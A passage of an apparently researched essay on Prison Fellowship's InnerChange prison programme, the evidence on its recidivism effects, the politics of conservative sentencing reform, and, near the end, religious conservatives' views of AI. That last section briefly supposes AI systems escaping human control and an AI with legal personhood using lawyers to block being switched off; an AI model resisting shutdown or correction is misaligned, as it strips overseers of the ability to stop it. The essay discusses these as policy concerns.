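| Entrants who did not graduate | 102 | 50.0% | 36.3% |
| Matched comparison group | 1,754 | 35.0% | 20.3% |
| Volunteers who did not get in | 560 | 29.3% | 19.1% |

InnerChange said in a June 2003 press release that graduates were 50 per cent less likely than the matched group to be arrested and 60 per cent less likely to return to prison, according to The Forward's *Faith-Based Prison Program’s Success Questioned*. Colson celebrated the findings with Bush at the White House.

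The comparison is a clear case of selection bias, which means crediting a programme with a difference that comes from how people ended up in each group. To graduate, a man had to finish the prison phases, complete at least six months of aftercare, and have held a job and been active in a church for the previous three months. Someone who went back to cocaine a few weeks after release would rarely meet these requirements, so the graduate group excluded many of the men for whom the programme had failed.

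If the 75 InnerChange graduates had returned to prison at the matched group's rate, about 15 would have gone back. Only 6 did, nine fewer than expected. But at the same rate about 21 of the 102 non-graduates would have gone back, and 37 did, sixteen more than expected. Crediting the programme with the first difference means explaining the second as well. Either the programme made non-graduates much more likely to return to prison, or the graduates already had better prospects.

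Mark Kleiman, a public policy scholar at UCLA, made this argument in Slate's *Faith-Based Fudging* (2003). He wrote that the programme had counted the winners and ignored the losers, and that only the result for all 177 entrants meant anything. Anne Piehl, a Harvard professor who had reviewed the study before publication, called the graduates-only comparison "cooking the books". Kleiman acknowledged that the report printed the disappointing figures. In it, Johnson and Larson wrote that participation was "not related to recidivism reduction", though their summary gave the graduates' results first.

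Kleiman also said that the entrants did somewhat worse than the comparison group. Their percentages were worse, but the gap is small enough to be due to chance. By a standard calculation, the figures are consistent with an effect on returns to prison anywhere from a fall of about 3 percentage points to a rise of about 11. If the two groups were alike, the study rules out a large benefit but does not show harm.

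### Johnson's defence

Johnson cancelled an interview with Slate and seems never to have published a direct answer to Kleiman, so the sources for his case are the report and his article in Corrections Today (2012). In the article, he gave the results for all entrants before those for graduates, and called the gradu­ates' results "initial evidence" that completing the programme is associated with less crime. He granted that this finding alone could not explain the association, but said interviews with prisoners and former prisoners had pointed to several causes, above all the mentors.

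The report had already considered whether InnerChange attracted the most sincere prisoners, who would have done well anyway. Chaplains told the researchers that some of the worst "cons" in Texas would apply to impress the parole board. Johnson and Larson concluded that motivation mattered but that they could not tell "which way the bias goes". That is a fair point about the men who entered, but it does not defend the comparison between graduates and everyone else, which is obviously biased in the programme's favour.

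The researchers also compared graduates with 51 participants whom the parole board had released before they could finish. They thought this might be the fairest comparison, because these men had not quit or misbehaved. Nearly half went back to prison, compared with 8 per cent of the graduates. But staff could graduate a man who left early if he made up the time in aftercare, and 40 of the 75 graduates had spent less than 16 months in the prison programme. Men who left early and did well could therefore become graduates, while those who left early and failed stayed in the other group, which could account for much of the gap.

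Johnson and Larson's best argument is that the study covered the programme's first participants, who went through it when it had staff turnover, too little meeting space and an unfinished curriculum. John DiIulio, who founded the research centre that first released the report, told Slate that one study rarely settles whether an idea works. A later version of InnerChange might have done better, and Minnesota provided a test of that.

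### The Minnesota study

InnerChange began in 2002 at Lino Lakes, a medium-security prison in Minnesota. From 2004, Prison Fellowship changed the curriculum to follow research on what reduces reoffending, supplementing some of the Bible teaching with work on criminal thinking, addiction and education.

The state's corrections department published a study of the programme in 2012, *An Outcome Evaluation of the InnerChange Freedom Initiative in Minnesota*, which covers men who left prison between August 2003 and December 2009. Grant Duwe, who directs research for the state's prisons, and Michelle King used propensity score matching. This method estimates from each man's record how likely he was to join the programme, then pairs each participant with a non-participant who was about equally likely to join. They based the estimate on 27 facts, including age, race, past convictions, prison discipline,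 risk score and religious affiliation. From a pool of 13,188 men, they found a match for each of the 366 participants with a risk score on file.

Matching made the two groups much more alike in time served. Participants had served an average of 52 months, compared with 23 months for the whole pool and 48 for the men chosen as matches. Duwe and King then followed both groups for an average of just over three years and adjusted for the remaining differences.

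| Outcome | Participants | Matched group | Reduction in risk after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrest | 42.1% | 51.1% | 26% |
| Reconviction | 25.4% | 34.2% | 35% |
| Prison for a new crime | 8.7% | 13.1% | 40% |
| Prison for breaking release rules | 33.1% | 36.3% | No significant effect |

These figures include the 154 men who dropped out before release, so they avoid the Texas mistake of counting only those who finished. That mistake can mislead even when a programme works. Only 2.4 per cent of the men who completed the prison phases returned to prison for a new crime, so comparing them alone with the matched group would have suggested that the programme cut such returns by about 80 per cent.

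The 40 per cent figure is imprecise. It comes from about 16 fewer men going to prison, and the margin of error runs from a reduction of about 3 per cent to one of more than 60 per cent. The rearrest result is more reliable because it is based on more cases. Duwe and King could count only arrests and convictions in Minnesota, though that limit applied to both groups.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database that rates programmes, overstates the result. It calls InnerChange "Promising" based on this one study and reports that 22 per cent of the comparison group returned to prison, but that is the rate for the whole unmatched pool. The matched group's rate was 13.1 per cent.

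Duwe later studied the programme's costs with Johnson in *Estimating the Benefits of a Faith-Based Correctional Program* (Duwe and Johnson, 2013). They estimated that it had saved Minnesota about $3 million, according to *Faith-based re-entry program for prisoners saves money, reduces recidivism, study finds* (2013). The saving depends on the earlier estimate of reoffending, so it adds no independent evidence that the programme works.

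### Faith, mentors and motivation

Matching can balance only what prison records contain. A record shows that a man called himself a Lutheran and had three disciplinary convictions, but not whether he had decided to stop selling drugs. InnerChange participants had volunteered for at least 18 months of early classes and evening study. If they were more determined than the prisoners they were matched with, some of the apparent benefit came from that determination rather than from the programme. Duwe and King acknowledged that their method could not remove this bias.

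Mentoring looks important, but the evidence for it has the same problem. Of the 366 Minnesota participants, 131 met a mentor both in prison and after release. One of those 131 (0.8 per cent) went back to prison for a new crime, compared with 14.5 per cent of the men who had no mentor. In Texas, men whose mentors were known to their parole officers also returned to prison less often. Mentors may well have helped these men stay out of trouble, but men who are getting into trouble also tend to stop seeing their mentors.

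Johnson and Larson describe JR, a Texas participant with four previous prison terms. His mentor drove him to church every Sunday from his release in April until June. Then JR moved out of his parents' house and left no phone number. By September he had quit his job and was using drugs, and police arrested him the evening before he was due to enter treatment. In the statistics he would count as a man who lost contact with his mentor and went back to prison. It is hard to tell from his story whether losing contact caused his other problems or resulted from them.

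The effect of religion is even harder to isolate. Men in the Minnesota programme got counselling, addiction classes, a separate housing unit and friends outside prison all at the same time, and the counselling and classes were taught from a Christian point of view. Non-Christians generally benefited about as much as Christians, which suggests that conversion was not essential, but the study included only about 13 men of other faiths and about 80 with no stated religion. Duwe and King thought that faith might bring hope and purpose, and that churches could supply more volunteers than a secular programme could easily find, but they could not say how much either contributed.

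Later work by Duwe and Johnson surveyed more than 2,000 Minnesota prisoners. According to Pepperdine University's *Pepperdine Center for Faith and the Common Good Publishes Research*, it found that prisoners who were more religious reoffended less only if they had less social support and more positive social identities.

White prisoners were more likely than others to join InnerChange, and to have a mentor both before and after release. The programme also worked significantly less well for minority participants on one measure, return to prison for a new crime. Duwe and King suspected that this was partly because minority participants were less likely to have lasting mentors.

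To separate these causes, researchers would need to assign volunteers at random to InnerChange or to a secular programme with the same hours, housing and mentoring. Nobody seems to have done this. *Prisons as Schools for Change* (2025) reports that, in a randomised trial in Illinois, moving men to a prison devoted to life skills and preparation for release did not significantly reduce reoffending. The trial did not test religion, but the programme shared some of InnerChange's secular aims.

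### The Iowa case

Prison Fellowship paid for its own teaching in Texas and Minnesota, but Iowa helped to pay for it. InnerChange opened at the state prison in Newton in 1999, and over the following years Iowa gave it about $1.5 million, partly from a fund raised from charges on prisoners' phone calls. Participants lived in a former honour unit with more privacy than ordinary cells. They could see their families more often and finish parole-required classes sooner.

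Americans United for Separation of Church and State, an advocacy group, sued in February 2003, arguing that Iowa was paying to indoctrinate prisoners in breach of the First Amendment's ban on establishing a religion. According to Moll, Prison Fellowship's president, Mark Earley, replied that the programme was lawful because it was purely voluntary. In 2006 a federal judge ruled against the programme and ordered it to leave Newton and repay the state.

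The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Iowa, upheld most of that decision in *Americans United v. Prison Fellowship* in December 2007. Iowa's early contracts were supposed to cover only the non-religious share of the costs. But the three judges, who included retired Supreme Court justice Sandra Day O'Connor, found that Bible study, worship and Christian teaching dominated the programme, and that the payments therefore advanced religion.

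Iowa later switched to a daily payment for each participant. Prison Fellowship compared this to a school voucher, which parents can spend at a religious school because they choose where it goes. The court rejected the comparison. Prisoners could refuse to join InnerChange, but they could not direct the money elsewhere because the state offered no secular programme that could receive it.

The appeals court held that Prison Fellowship could keep most of the disputed money, which it had earned before the 2006 ruling, because it had provided the services under contracts that both sides believed were valid. It had to return money received after the ruling. Iowa ended the programme in 2008.

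The decision limited what the state could pay for but did not restrict privately funded prison ministry. By 2012 there were eight InnerChange programmes in five states. Private funding avoids the legal problem of separating religious costs from secular ones, but researchers still can't tell which part works because the programmes combine religious and secular elements.

### The Prison Fellowship Academy

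InnerChange has since become the Prison Fellowship Academy, which is still open to people of any faith. Prison Fellowship describes it as 500 hours of teaching on criminal thinking, life skills, addiction and the effects of crime on victims, according to the Berkley Center's *How the Last Bipartisan Issue in Congress Continues to Draw Support*.

The published evidence on the Academy is weaker than the Minnesota study. Moore and Shannon (2022) compared test answers from before and after the course for 112 men who completed it in four prisons, and found significantly less "criminal thinking" afterwards. The comparison excluded men who dropped out, and after a year of lessons, participants may have learned which answers sound right. The tests also do not measure what participants did after release.

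Research abroad has not yet filled the gap. Prison Fellowship International's *Pepperdine/PFI Preliminary Data Overview* (2026) describes a study by Johnson and Sung Joon Jang of four other faith-based programmes in Colombian prisons. The study examines changes in identity, wellbeing and the risk of aggression. The overview describes lower reoffending as a future possibility.

Supporters still cite the results for the Texas graduates. WORLD's *Effective Compassion*, a podcast from a Christian news organisation, says only 5 per cent of early InnerChange graduates went back to prison within 16 months of release. The figure appears to come from a misread table in Johnson and Larson's report, where 5 per cent is the two-year return-to-prison rate for graduates who had spent less than 16 months in the prison programme.

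The federal government has nevertheless endorsed the Academy. The Bureau of Prisons at first refused to approve it, saying that it would take too many resources and that the bureau already had comparable courses. According to testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, the bureau did not hold its own programmes to the same standard of evidence. By June 2026 the bureau had changed its position. When the Academy opened at El Reno, the bureau called it the first nonprofit programme formally designated as "evidence-based" under the First Step Act, but cited no study of reoffending.

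The designation has practical value because eligible federal prisoners can earn credit towards earlier release or home confinement by taking approved courses. Secular courses earn credit too, so prisoners have more choice than they did in Iowa. If more men apply at El Reno than the unit can hold, the bureau could award places by lottery and get the random comparison that Johnson and Larson had wanted in Texas.

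## How much religion changed conservative policy, and where it stopped

Republican states began in earnest to pass laws limiting imprisonment in 2007, nearly thirty years after Colson first lobbied for the prisoners at Walla Walla. His argument had stayed the same throughout, so it cannot by itself explain why conservatives acted when they did. Dagan and Teles think Colson could have done little about sentencing while being tough on crime still won elections.

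### What Dagan and Teles think caused the change

In Dagan and Teles's account, the most important change was that voters stopped rewarding harshness on crime. Public fear lasted several years after crime began to fall, and the Democrats' own harsh laws made it hard to attack them as weak. By the 2000s, a Republican who favoured shorter sentences was no longer giving up a winning issue.

Republicans also took control of most southern states in this period. They needed the crime issue less once they were winning anyway, and they now had sole responsibility for state budgets, including prison spending. Many of the newer legislators had entered politics after the 1980s and distrusted government more than their elders did. Conservatives had long complained that public agencies grow, waste money and fail, but had made an exception for police and prisons, which the newer legislators saw less reason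 to keep.

Nobody with real power in the party blocked the reforms. Police and prosecutors fought many of them, but the party does not depend on those groups. A few committed insiders, among them Colson, Nolan and Julie Stewart, had taken up the cause when it was deeply unpopular and settled for small gains. When the politics changed, they already had arguments, allies and a record.

Dagan and Teles call only one of these causes, the decline of crime as an election issue, "necessary—but not sufficient." They nearly call the insiders necessary too, writing that change happened "only because" particular people were well placed to use the opening. They do not call any of the causes sufficient.

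The history supports fairly well the claim that reform depended on voters worrying less about crime. Justice Fellowship asked the states for alternatives to prison in the 1980s, when crime was a winning issue, and the prison population kept growing. It is harder to show that reform also needed insiders like Colson and Nolan. A good test would be whether reform happened in a Republican state where voters had stopped worrying about crime and nobody connected to either man had been at work. Such a state would be hard to find, because by the 2000s their friends and broadcasts reached conservatives nearly everywhere.

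Reason's *Conservatives Against Incarceration*, a review of the book Dagan and Teles later published, criticizes them for explaining how conservatives changed better than why. The reviewer thinks the expense and failure of prisons persuaded legislators, and that without those pressures the same activists would have achieved only speaking engagements and "ornamental change". The review also points to rural drug use. Between 2000 and 2009, imprisonment rates fell steeply for Black Americans and rose for white Americans, especially women. The rise was probably due to mandatory sentences for methamphetamine, and it meant that Republican legislators were increasingly sending their own voters to prison.

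That explanation is plausible but not very flattering, since it suggests that some conservatives became more merciful when prisoners began to look like their neighbours. But the review does not name a legislator who changed his vote for this reason. It also credits the Tea Party, the anti-tax movement that arose in 2009, with ending the party's tolerance of prison spending. That fits Georgia, which passed its reforms from 2011, better than Texas, which acted two years before the movement began.

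### Texas in 2007

Texas is a good place to compare these causes because it was the first big conservative state to change course, and it had been among the harshest. It executed more people than any other state, and it added more than 100,000 prison cells between 1987 and 2000.

The work began on the left around 2000, when a few activists at the Texas branch of the American Civil Liberties Union started to cooperate with conservative legislators. In the town of Tulia, police had rounded up dozens of Black residents on bogus charges, and the activists used the scandal to win some changes in policing. They lobbied partly by citing the biblical commandment against bearing false witness. One of them, Scott Henson, became close to Ray Allen, a Republican representative who shared his worries about government surveillance.

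Henson's group saw an advantage when Republicans won the Texas House in 2002. The group wrote in a strategy paper that Democrats avoided reform for fear of looking soft on crime, while Republicans could stand out from one another by supporting it. Allen became chairman of the corrections committee in 2003 and proposed reducing basic drug possession from a felony to a misdemeanour. A compromise version passed.

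His successor, Jerry Madden, was a reliable conservative who opposed abortion and gay marriage and knew little about prisons. Madden said that the Speaker, Tom Craddick, had ordered him not to build any more prisons. He teamed up with John Whitmire, a Democratic senator who had helped steer the prison building of the 1990s. In 2005 they passed a bill to shorten probation, reasoning that officers would supervise people better if they had fewer of them. Governor Rick Perry vetoed it, citing objections from prosecutors.

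By 2007 the prisons were over capacity, and analysts expected another 14,000 inmates within five years, an increase of 9 per cent. Madden had asked activists from left and right to revise the probation plan. The legislature passed the new version and put about $240 million into programmes to reduce reoffending, including addiction treatment and short spells in custody for people who broke minor probation rules and would otherwise have gone back to prison. This time Perry signed it. The forecast growth did not happen, and in 2011 Texas closed a prison for the first time in its history.

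Texas had a budget surplus in 2007, before the recession began. It could have paid for new prisons, so the reform was not a response to a shortage of money. Madden and Craddick still acted on cost, because they thought prisons were a poor use of public funds even when the state had plenty to spend. Dagan and Teles's point about distrust of government therefore fits Texas well.

Religion's influence is harder to find here. Dagan and Teles report no religious motive for Madden's work on prisons, although his record on abortion probably protected him from being called a liberal. The main link to Colson is Tim Dunn, who had heard him on the radio and had paid for Marc Levin's post at the Texas Public Policy Foundation two years earlier. If Dunn had never heard Colson, the prisons would still have been full, the Speaker would still have refused to build more, and the Council of State Governments,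 a bipartisan association of state officials, would probably still have done the analysis behind the plan.

Dunn's money made more difference afterwards. Levin described the Texas reforms to think tanks and legislators in Colorado, Ohio and South Carolina, while Madden gave talks from South Carolina to North Dakota. It was hard to accuse Texas of being soft on crime. Georgia, Mississippi and other states followed with lower penalties for nonviolent crimes, drug courts and earlier release for good behaviour. By 2016, about 33 states had passed packages of such reforms with technical help from Pew and its partners, according to Washington Monthly.

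These laws mostly affected low-level offenders. A group that included leaders of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Sentencing Project criticised both the depth of the cuts and how the savings were spent. The Open Society Institute had originally proposed spending them on schools, clinics and parks in the neighbourhoods that sent the most people to prison, but most of the money instead went to probation, halfway houses and other parts of the justice system. Dagan and Teles accept that the approach has limits but think it was much better than what came before.

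### Their conditions for doing it again

Dagan and Teles doubt that many other causes could follow this path. Reformers would need an issue on which the old position no longer wins votes and no major group in the party is determined to defend it. They would also need leaders with unquestioned loyalty to the movement, political skill and the patience to work for years with little success. A convincing story of personal conversion helps counter the suspicion that the other side has bought these leaders. Outside funders would have to support groups that already have roots in the movement, leave the message to them and let them take the credit.

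The issue should also lend itself to an argument against government power. Dagan and Teles suggest military spending, surveillance and the arming of police as candidates. They think the method is unlikely to work on issues where the goal is more regulation, taxes or spending, such as health insurance and global warming. On those issues, they write, a coalition within a single party is the only way forward.

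Some of the laws that Colson's allies supported do not fit this rule neatly. The Prison Rape Elimination Act brought federal regulation of state prisons, but it regulated government agencies rather than private companies, and no industry important to Republicans stood to lose from it. The Second Chance Act spent public money, but the sums in both laws were small. The exception is therefore narrower than it first appears. Religious conservatives can evidently support regulation when they see a moral outrage and face few powerful opponents.

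### Religious belief and the wish to punish

Colson assumed that Christians who took forgiveness seriously would think differently about prisoners. Some survey research supports this, though earlier studies had mostly linked religion to punitive views. Members of fundamentalist churches, which stress the literal truth of the Bible and obedience to God, tended to want harsher courts and more executions.

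Applegate and colleagues (2000), in *Forgiveness and Fundamentalism*, measured both kinds of belief. In 1996 they sent questionnaires to 1,000 randomly chosen Ohio residents and received 559 replies. The respondents were older, whiter and more male than the state as a whole. They rated their agreement, on a six-point scale, with statements that forgiveness is a duty, that it has no limit if the offender repents, and that one should hate the sin but love the sinner.

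After adjusting for party, ideology, age, sex, experience of crime and other religious beliefs, the researchers found that each extra point on the forgiveness scale was associated with about 42 per cent lower odds of supporting the death penalty. Overall, 76 per cent supported it. For a person with that average likelihood of support, one more point would correspond to a likelihood of about 65 per cent. Being a Democrat rather than a Republican was associated with about 53 per cent lower odds. Each point of forgiveness was also associated with roughly double the odds of choosing rehabilitation as the main purpose of prison.

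After the adjustments, forgiveness had no significant link with thinking that local courts were too lenient. Taking the Bible literally had no significant link with support for the death penalty, but literalists were less likely to think rehabilitation important. Together, the religious measures accounted for only about 11 per cent of the variation in a general index of punitive attitudes.

Unnever, Cullen and Bartkowski reported in 2006 that Americans who saw God as close and loving were less likely to support executions. In a later paper, the same three researchers found that a close relationship with a loving God predicted opposition to abortion as well as the death penalty. Both papers used a 2004 national survey that had no good measure of belief in an angry or judging God. People who see God as loving might be less inclined to see him as severe, and that could explain the results.

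In *Divine Justice*, Bader, Desmond and colleagues (2010) tried to separate the two beliefs. Byron Johnson, who had evaluated the InnerChange programme in Texas, was one of the four researchers. They used a 2005 Gallup survey of 1,721 Americans that measured beliefs about God's love, involvement in the world, anger and judgment on separate scales. About 1,090 people answered enough questions to be included in the main analyses. Once the researchers accounted for anger and judgment, belief in a loving God no longer consistently predicted attitudes to punishment. Each extra point on the judgment scale, which ran from 4 to 20, was associated with 11 per cent higher odds of strongly opposing, rather than strongly favouring, abolition of the death penalty.

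Bader and colleagues' results for churchgoing are more encouraging for reformers. Each step up a nine-step attendance scale went with about 29 per cent lower odds of strongly agreeing, rather than strongly disagreeing, that the federal government should punish criminals more harshly. Each step towards a literal reading of the Bible nearly tripled those odds. They infer that the people who most favour harsh punishment are probably literalists who seldom go to church.

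Colson's approach fits these findings better than a general appeal to God's love would. He told evangelicals what they owed to a sinner who repents, which is close to what Applegate measured, and never asked them to give up their belief in a God who judges. He also recruited volunteers through churches, where he would mostly have met regular attenders. However, none of the studies followed people over time. Lenient people may be drawn to sermons on forgiveness, and harsh people may stop listening to them, without either group changing its views.

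### Leaders and congregations

Evangelical leaders' views on prison had changed considerably by the 2010s. In a National Association of Evangelicals poll of its board, which includes the heads of denominations, only 2 per cent did not support alternatives to prison for nonviolent offenders. An earlier poll found that nearly all of them had visited a prison. The association's president, Leith Anderson, also endorsed the 2017 Justice Declaration, which described a "crisis of overcriminalization", according to Christian Today's *US evangelical leaders call for urgent prison reform*.

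Their congregations agree with the general principles. Barna's *Christian Viewpoints on Criminal Justice and the People It Impacts* (2024), a survey for Prison Fellowship, found that 89 per cent of practising Christians said criminal justice should lead to restoration. The same share would offer a second chance to people who have completed their sentences. But such statements are easy to agree with and leave open how long sentences should be.

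Evangelicals seem less committed to reform when asked about their priorities. Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Support Prison Reform in Theory, But Less in Practice* (2020) reports further results from Barna's 2019 survey, which defined practising evangelicals as people with evangelical beliefs who had been to church in the past month. Only 22 per cent of them said their church had raised awareness of criminal justice in the previous six months, compared with 65 per cent for the sanctity of life and 46 per cent for homelessness. They were also slightly less likely than other Christians to say that a politician's position on reform would affect their vote. Jon Kelly, a Chicago pastor who had served six years for murder, told the magazine that most people want former prisoners to have second chances "as long as it doesn't involve me".

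In a later survey of about 1,000 evangelicals on 11 public issues, a majority considered criminal justice and sentencing reform mostly political rather than religious, according to The Christian Post, although Colson had spent his life arguing otherwise. The Washington Times (2024) also covered the survey. Support for the death penalty also remained high. In a 2021 Pew poll reported by Deseret News, 75 per cent of white evangelicals favoured it, compared with 60 per cent of all adults. Colson himself came to support executions late in life, so this is a poor measure of his influence.

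The leaders seem to have gone further than ordinary churchgoers. The size of the gap is uncertain because the surveys asked different questions, and the association's board had to consider only nonviolent offenders. For a long time the gap may not have mattered much. A legislator voting for drug courts in 2012 only needed churchgoers not to object, and most churchgoers were thinking about other things. But voters who care little about a reform are unlikely to defend it when a rival promises to repeal it.

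### Griffith's criticism and the replies

Aaron Griffith, a historian of evangelicals and punishment, thinks that evangelical reformers' own theology held them back. They believed that society improves when individuals repent, so they focused on converting and befriending prisoners and seldom asked why the country had so many. In *God's Law and Order*, a review of Griffith's book, Payne, a Baptist pastor who has volunteered in prisons, reports Griffith's view that the ministries had mistaken ideas about crime and avoided the subject of race. Griffith does not think they meant any harm, and writes of a "smoothing over of racial complications, however unintentional".

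The Black evangelist Tom Skinner had made a similar complaint more bluntly half a century earlier. In December 1970, at a student missionary conference in Urbana, Illinois, he told thousands of young evangelicals why their message met resistance in Black neighbourhoods. He said that people who proclaimed Christ as the answer went home to the suburbs and voted for law-and-order candidates who would keep the system as it was. Skinner believed in conversion as firmly as Colson did, but he objected to white Christians who treated it as a substitute for changing laws and institutions that benefited them.

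Law & Liberty's *Did Evangelicals Shape America's Mass Incarceration?* disputes Griffith's larger claim that evangelicals helped cause the growth of prisons. The reviewer objects that Griffith relies on the sermons and writings of a handful of leaders. For Billy Graham's preaching to increase imprisonment, churchgoers had to absorb it, put it ahead of other issues when they voted, and elect politicians who passed laws that police and prosecutors then enforced. Violent crime was rising in the 1960s and 1970s, and Americans of every kind demanded more policing, so rising crime could explain both the sermons and the growth of prisons. Payne was left with a similar question, whether evangelicals led the demand for law and order or followed it.

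The Law & Liberty reviewer also thinks Griffith is too quick to dismiss Black ministers who asked for more policing in the 1920s as men trying to please white leaders. The ministers may have wanted protection for congregations that suffered more than their share of violence. Wanting that protection is compatible with believing that racism and poverty cause crime.

The objection about cause is a good one, but it also applies to Colson. A few leaders' words cannot show that evangelicals built the prisons or turned conservatives against them. Falling crime could explain both the new sermons and the new laws. The evidence for Colson's own influence is somewhat stronger, because Gingrich and Dunn named him as the reason they took up the issue and his staff worked on particular bills. There is no comparable evidence for the influence of the wider evangelical public.

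The review offers less against Griffith's point about conversion, which Prison Fellowship's record partly supports. The group's lobbying clearly went beyond saving souls, but it usually avoided race and mostly left long sentences for violent crime alone. Its belief in personal responsibility and its wish to keep conservative allies each gave it a reason for both choices, and the two motives are hard to separate using Griffith's evidence.

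### Support since 2020

Murders rose by nearly 30 per cent in 2020, the largest single-year increase on record. Much of conservatives' support for reform then weakened, as would be expected if they had changed their minds only because voters had stopped caring about crime. In Gallup figures reported by Baptist News Global, 58 per cent of Americans said the justice system was not tough enough on crime, up 17 points since 2020. Three-quarters of Republicans agreed, and only 7 per cent thought it too tough. In 2024 the Pew Research Center found that 81 per cent of Donald Trump's supporters thought the system not tough enough, twice the share of Joe Biden's supporters.

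Polls by reform groups look steadier. ACLU's *New Polling Demonstrates Ongoing Support for Criminal Justice Reform* (2024) reports strong support for reducing prison and jail populations, largely unchanged from 2022, though much of the shift in mood had already happened by then. Voice of the People's *Sentencing Reform* helps explain how both kinds of poll can be right. Its researchers showed people arguments on each side. Among Republicans, 74 per cent were convinced by the argument that mandatory minimum sentences for nonviolent criminals are unjust, and about 70 per cent by the argument that relaxing them would increase crime, so at least four in ten must have accepted both. These voters could support keeping or relaxing the minimums, depending on which argument they had heard more recently or had more reason to believe.

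Some Republican politicians then turned against reforms their party had backed. Ron DeSantis voted for the House version of the First Step Act as a congressman in 2018, but when he ran for president in 2023 he called the law a "jailbreak bill" and promised to seek its repeal. Louisiana's Republican legislature passed a large package of sentencing reforms in 2017, with support from business groups and the Louisiana Family Forum, a Christian lobby. In 2024 the legislature and a new Republican governor, Jeff Landry, undid much of it. They abolished parole for nearly everyone who committed a crime from that August on and required most prisoners to serve at least 85 per cent of their sentences. The same year, Californians voted by about two to one to reverse parts of Proposition 47, the measure that B. Wayne Hughes Jr. had helped to pay for.

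Governor Bill Lee of Tennessee, a Republican and an evangelical, had mentored men leaving prison through a Christian prison ministry in Nashville before he took office. In 2022 the Republican leaders of the legislature passed a bill requiring people convicted of certain violent crimes to serve their whole sentences. Lee warned that it would increase reoffending, create more victims and cost more money. He refused to sign it but did not veto it, and it became law. His ministry work had evidently shaped his view of the policy, but he did not have enough support in his own party to stop it.

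Murder began to fall again in 2022, and by 2024 the rate was back to about its 2019 level. Louisiana toughened its laws anyway, much as Congress had passed the 1994 crime bill after violent crime had started to decline. According to the Justice Department, the number of people in state and federal prisons fell from 1.43 million at the end of 2019 to about 1.2 million two years later, mainly because the pandemic slowed the courts and reduced prison admissions. The number then rose by about 2 per cent in both 2022 and 2023 but remained far below the 2009 peak of 1.6 million, so the country had not returned to the prison growth of the 1980s and 1990s.

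Conservatives have supported help for people leaving prison more steadily than they have supported shorter sentences. In June 2025 the Trump administration told federal prison staff to use the First Step and Second Chance Acts to move eligible people to home confinement sooner. The next month Trump signed a law that permanently applied mandatory minimum sentences to trafficking chemical relatives of fentanyl. In its April 2026 campaign, Prison Fellowship focused on the legal barriers people face after release, noting that nearly one in three American adults has a criminal record. A politician can vote to remove those barriers, or to reward a prisoner for taking classes, without saying that the original sentence was too long.

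## What religious conservatives say and do about AI

Religious conservatives who speak about AI mostly worry about harms that people can already see. They want to keep chatbots from harming children and fear for people's jobs, and some object to weapons that choose whom to kill. A smaller number also warn about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The same few beliefs come up in all these debates, but they support some policies much better than others.

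### What the religious arguments support

Most Christian writing on AI starts from the belief that God made human beings in his image. TaxProf Blog's *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (2026), a reprint of an evangelical writer's op-ed, calls this belief foundational and argues that the market alone will not protect children, truth or human dignity. If people have dignity whatever their abilities, a company has no right to exploit a lonely teenager's affection to keep him talking, and an employer should not value workers only for what machines cannot yet do. The belief is therefore a good reason for laws against exploiting people.

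It also gives Christians a reason to deny that an AI system can have the same standing as a person. In December 2026 the press reported a statement by religious leaders against legal personhood for AI. InfoVaticana's *Cordileone, Golka y otros líderes católicos de EE. UU. firman una carta* (2026) counts nearly 150 religious and technology leaders, including the American archbishops Cordileone and Golka. WORLD's *Religious leaders join pushback against AI personhood* (2026) counts more than 200 clergy, theologians and interfaith leaders. If these are the same statement, it was probably still gaining signatures. Personhood also matters a little for loss of control, because an AI system with legal rights might own property, or have lawyers who could go to court to stop anyone from switching it off.

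Some Christians defend human uniqueness by insisting that machines cannot really understand, reason or create. Theopolis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God* faults them for putting people and machines on a single scale, as Silicon Valley does, because they will need a new defence every time the machines improve. This criticism is sound, and the traditional teaching on human worth does not need the comparison. But a belief about human worth is not evidence about whether people could control a superintelligence (AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all mental tasks). In Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues*, Samuel holds that AI can never be conscious in the way humans are. He may be right, but an AI system would not need to be conscious to break into a power grid.

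The charge of idolatry is about how people treat AI once it exists. Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* reports that a Vatican document of January 2025 calls it idolatry to substitute something people have made for God, and warns that AI may prove more seductive than the idols of the Bible because it can speak, or seems to. On this view, people go wrong when they look to a machine for the comfort or moral guidance that should come from God and from one another. This is a good reason to worry about AI companions (chatbots that act as friends or lovers), but it has less to do with whether a company can control its models, since a company could lose control of a machine that nobody worshipped.

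Accusing AI companies of "playing God" is different, because it condemns them for what they are trying to make. Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover*, a report on British Christians, quotes two ministers who bring up the Tower of Babel. In Genesis, people built the tower to reach heaven and make a name for themselves. One of the ministers, the astrophysicist David Wilkinson, says people have always used technology to seek fame, fortune and security apart from God.

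This argument comes closest to a religious case against superintelligence, because on this view the attempt would be presumptuous even if it harmed nobody. But people have also accused doctors of playing God with vaccines and fertility treatment, and most Christians now accept at least vaccines. Anyone who makes the argument has to explain why superintelligence crosses a line that other inventions do not. Loss of control could be that explanation, because people might be unable to stop a superintelligence, whereas the builders at Babel could have stopped work on their tower.

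Arguments about work also go back to Genesis, where God puts Adam in a garden to tend it before the Fall. Many Christians conclude that work is part of a good life as well as a way to earn money. In *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* (Chow, 2025), Father Michael Baggot, a professor in Rome, says labour matters for the inner growth and community ties it brings. He does not think it is enough to give displaced workers money and tell them to get out of the way. This view favours policies that keep people in jobs over cash payments alone.

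Russell Moore, the evangelical editor at large of Christianity Today, wrote in February that the upheaval in jobs might be good for believers in one respect, according to Christianity Today's *The Weekend 2/21/26* (2026). He argued that they had come to mistake a vocation for a fixed plan.

Of religious conservatives' concerns about AI, protecting children depends least on theology. Baggot has advised Megan Garcia, whose son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after falling in love with a chatbot. Michael Grayston, a pastor near Austin, Texas, told Chow he fears that teenagers in a crisis will turn to an AI friend because talking to one is easier than talking to a real friend, and that they will grow more isolated. Parents of any religion or none can share his concern, which helps explain why this cause has advanced furthest in Congress.

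Stewardship is the belief that God has put people in charge of creation and will hold them to account for how they use it. A coalition of faith leaders told Congress in 2025 that AI, like fire, language or law, "is a tool to be stewarded wisely". That framing appeals to people who want limits on AI but not a ban. But a steward has to be able to manage what he is in charge of. If nobody could control a superintelligence, good stewardship would seem to mean not building one, though the coalition did not take the argument that far.

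### Christian reasons to welcome AI, or not to fear it

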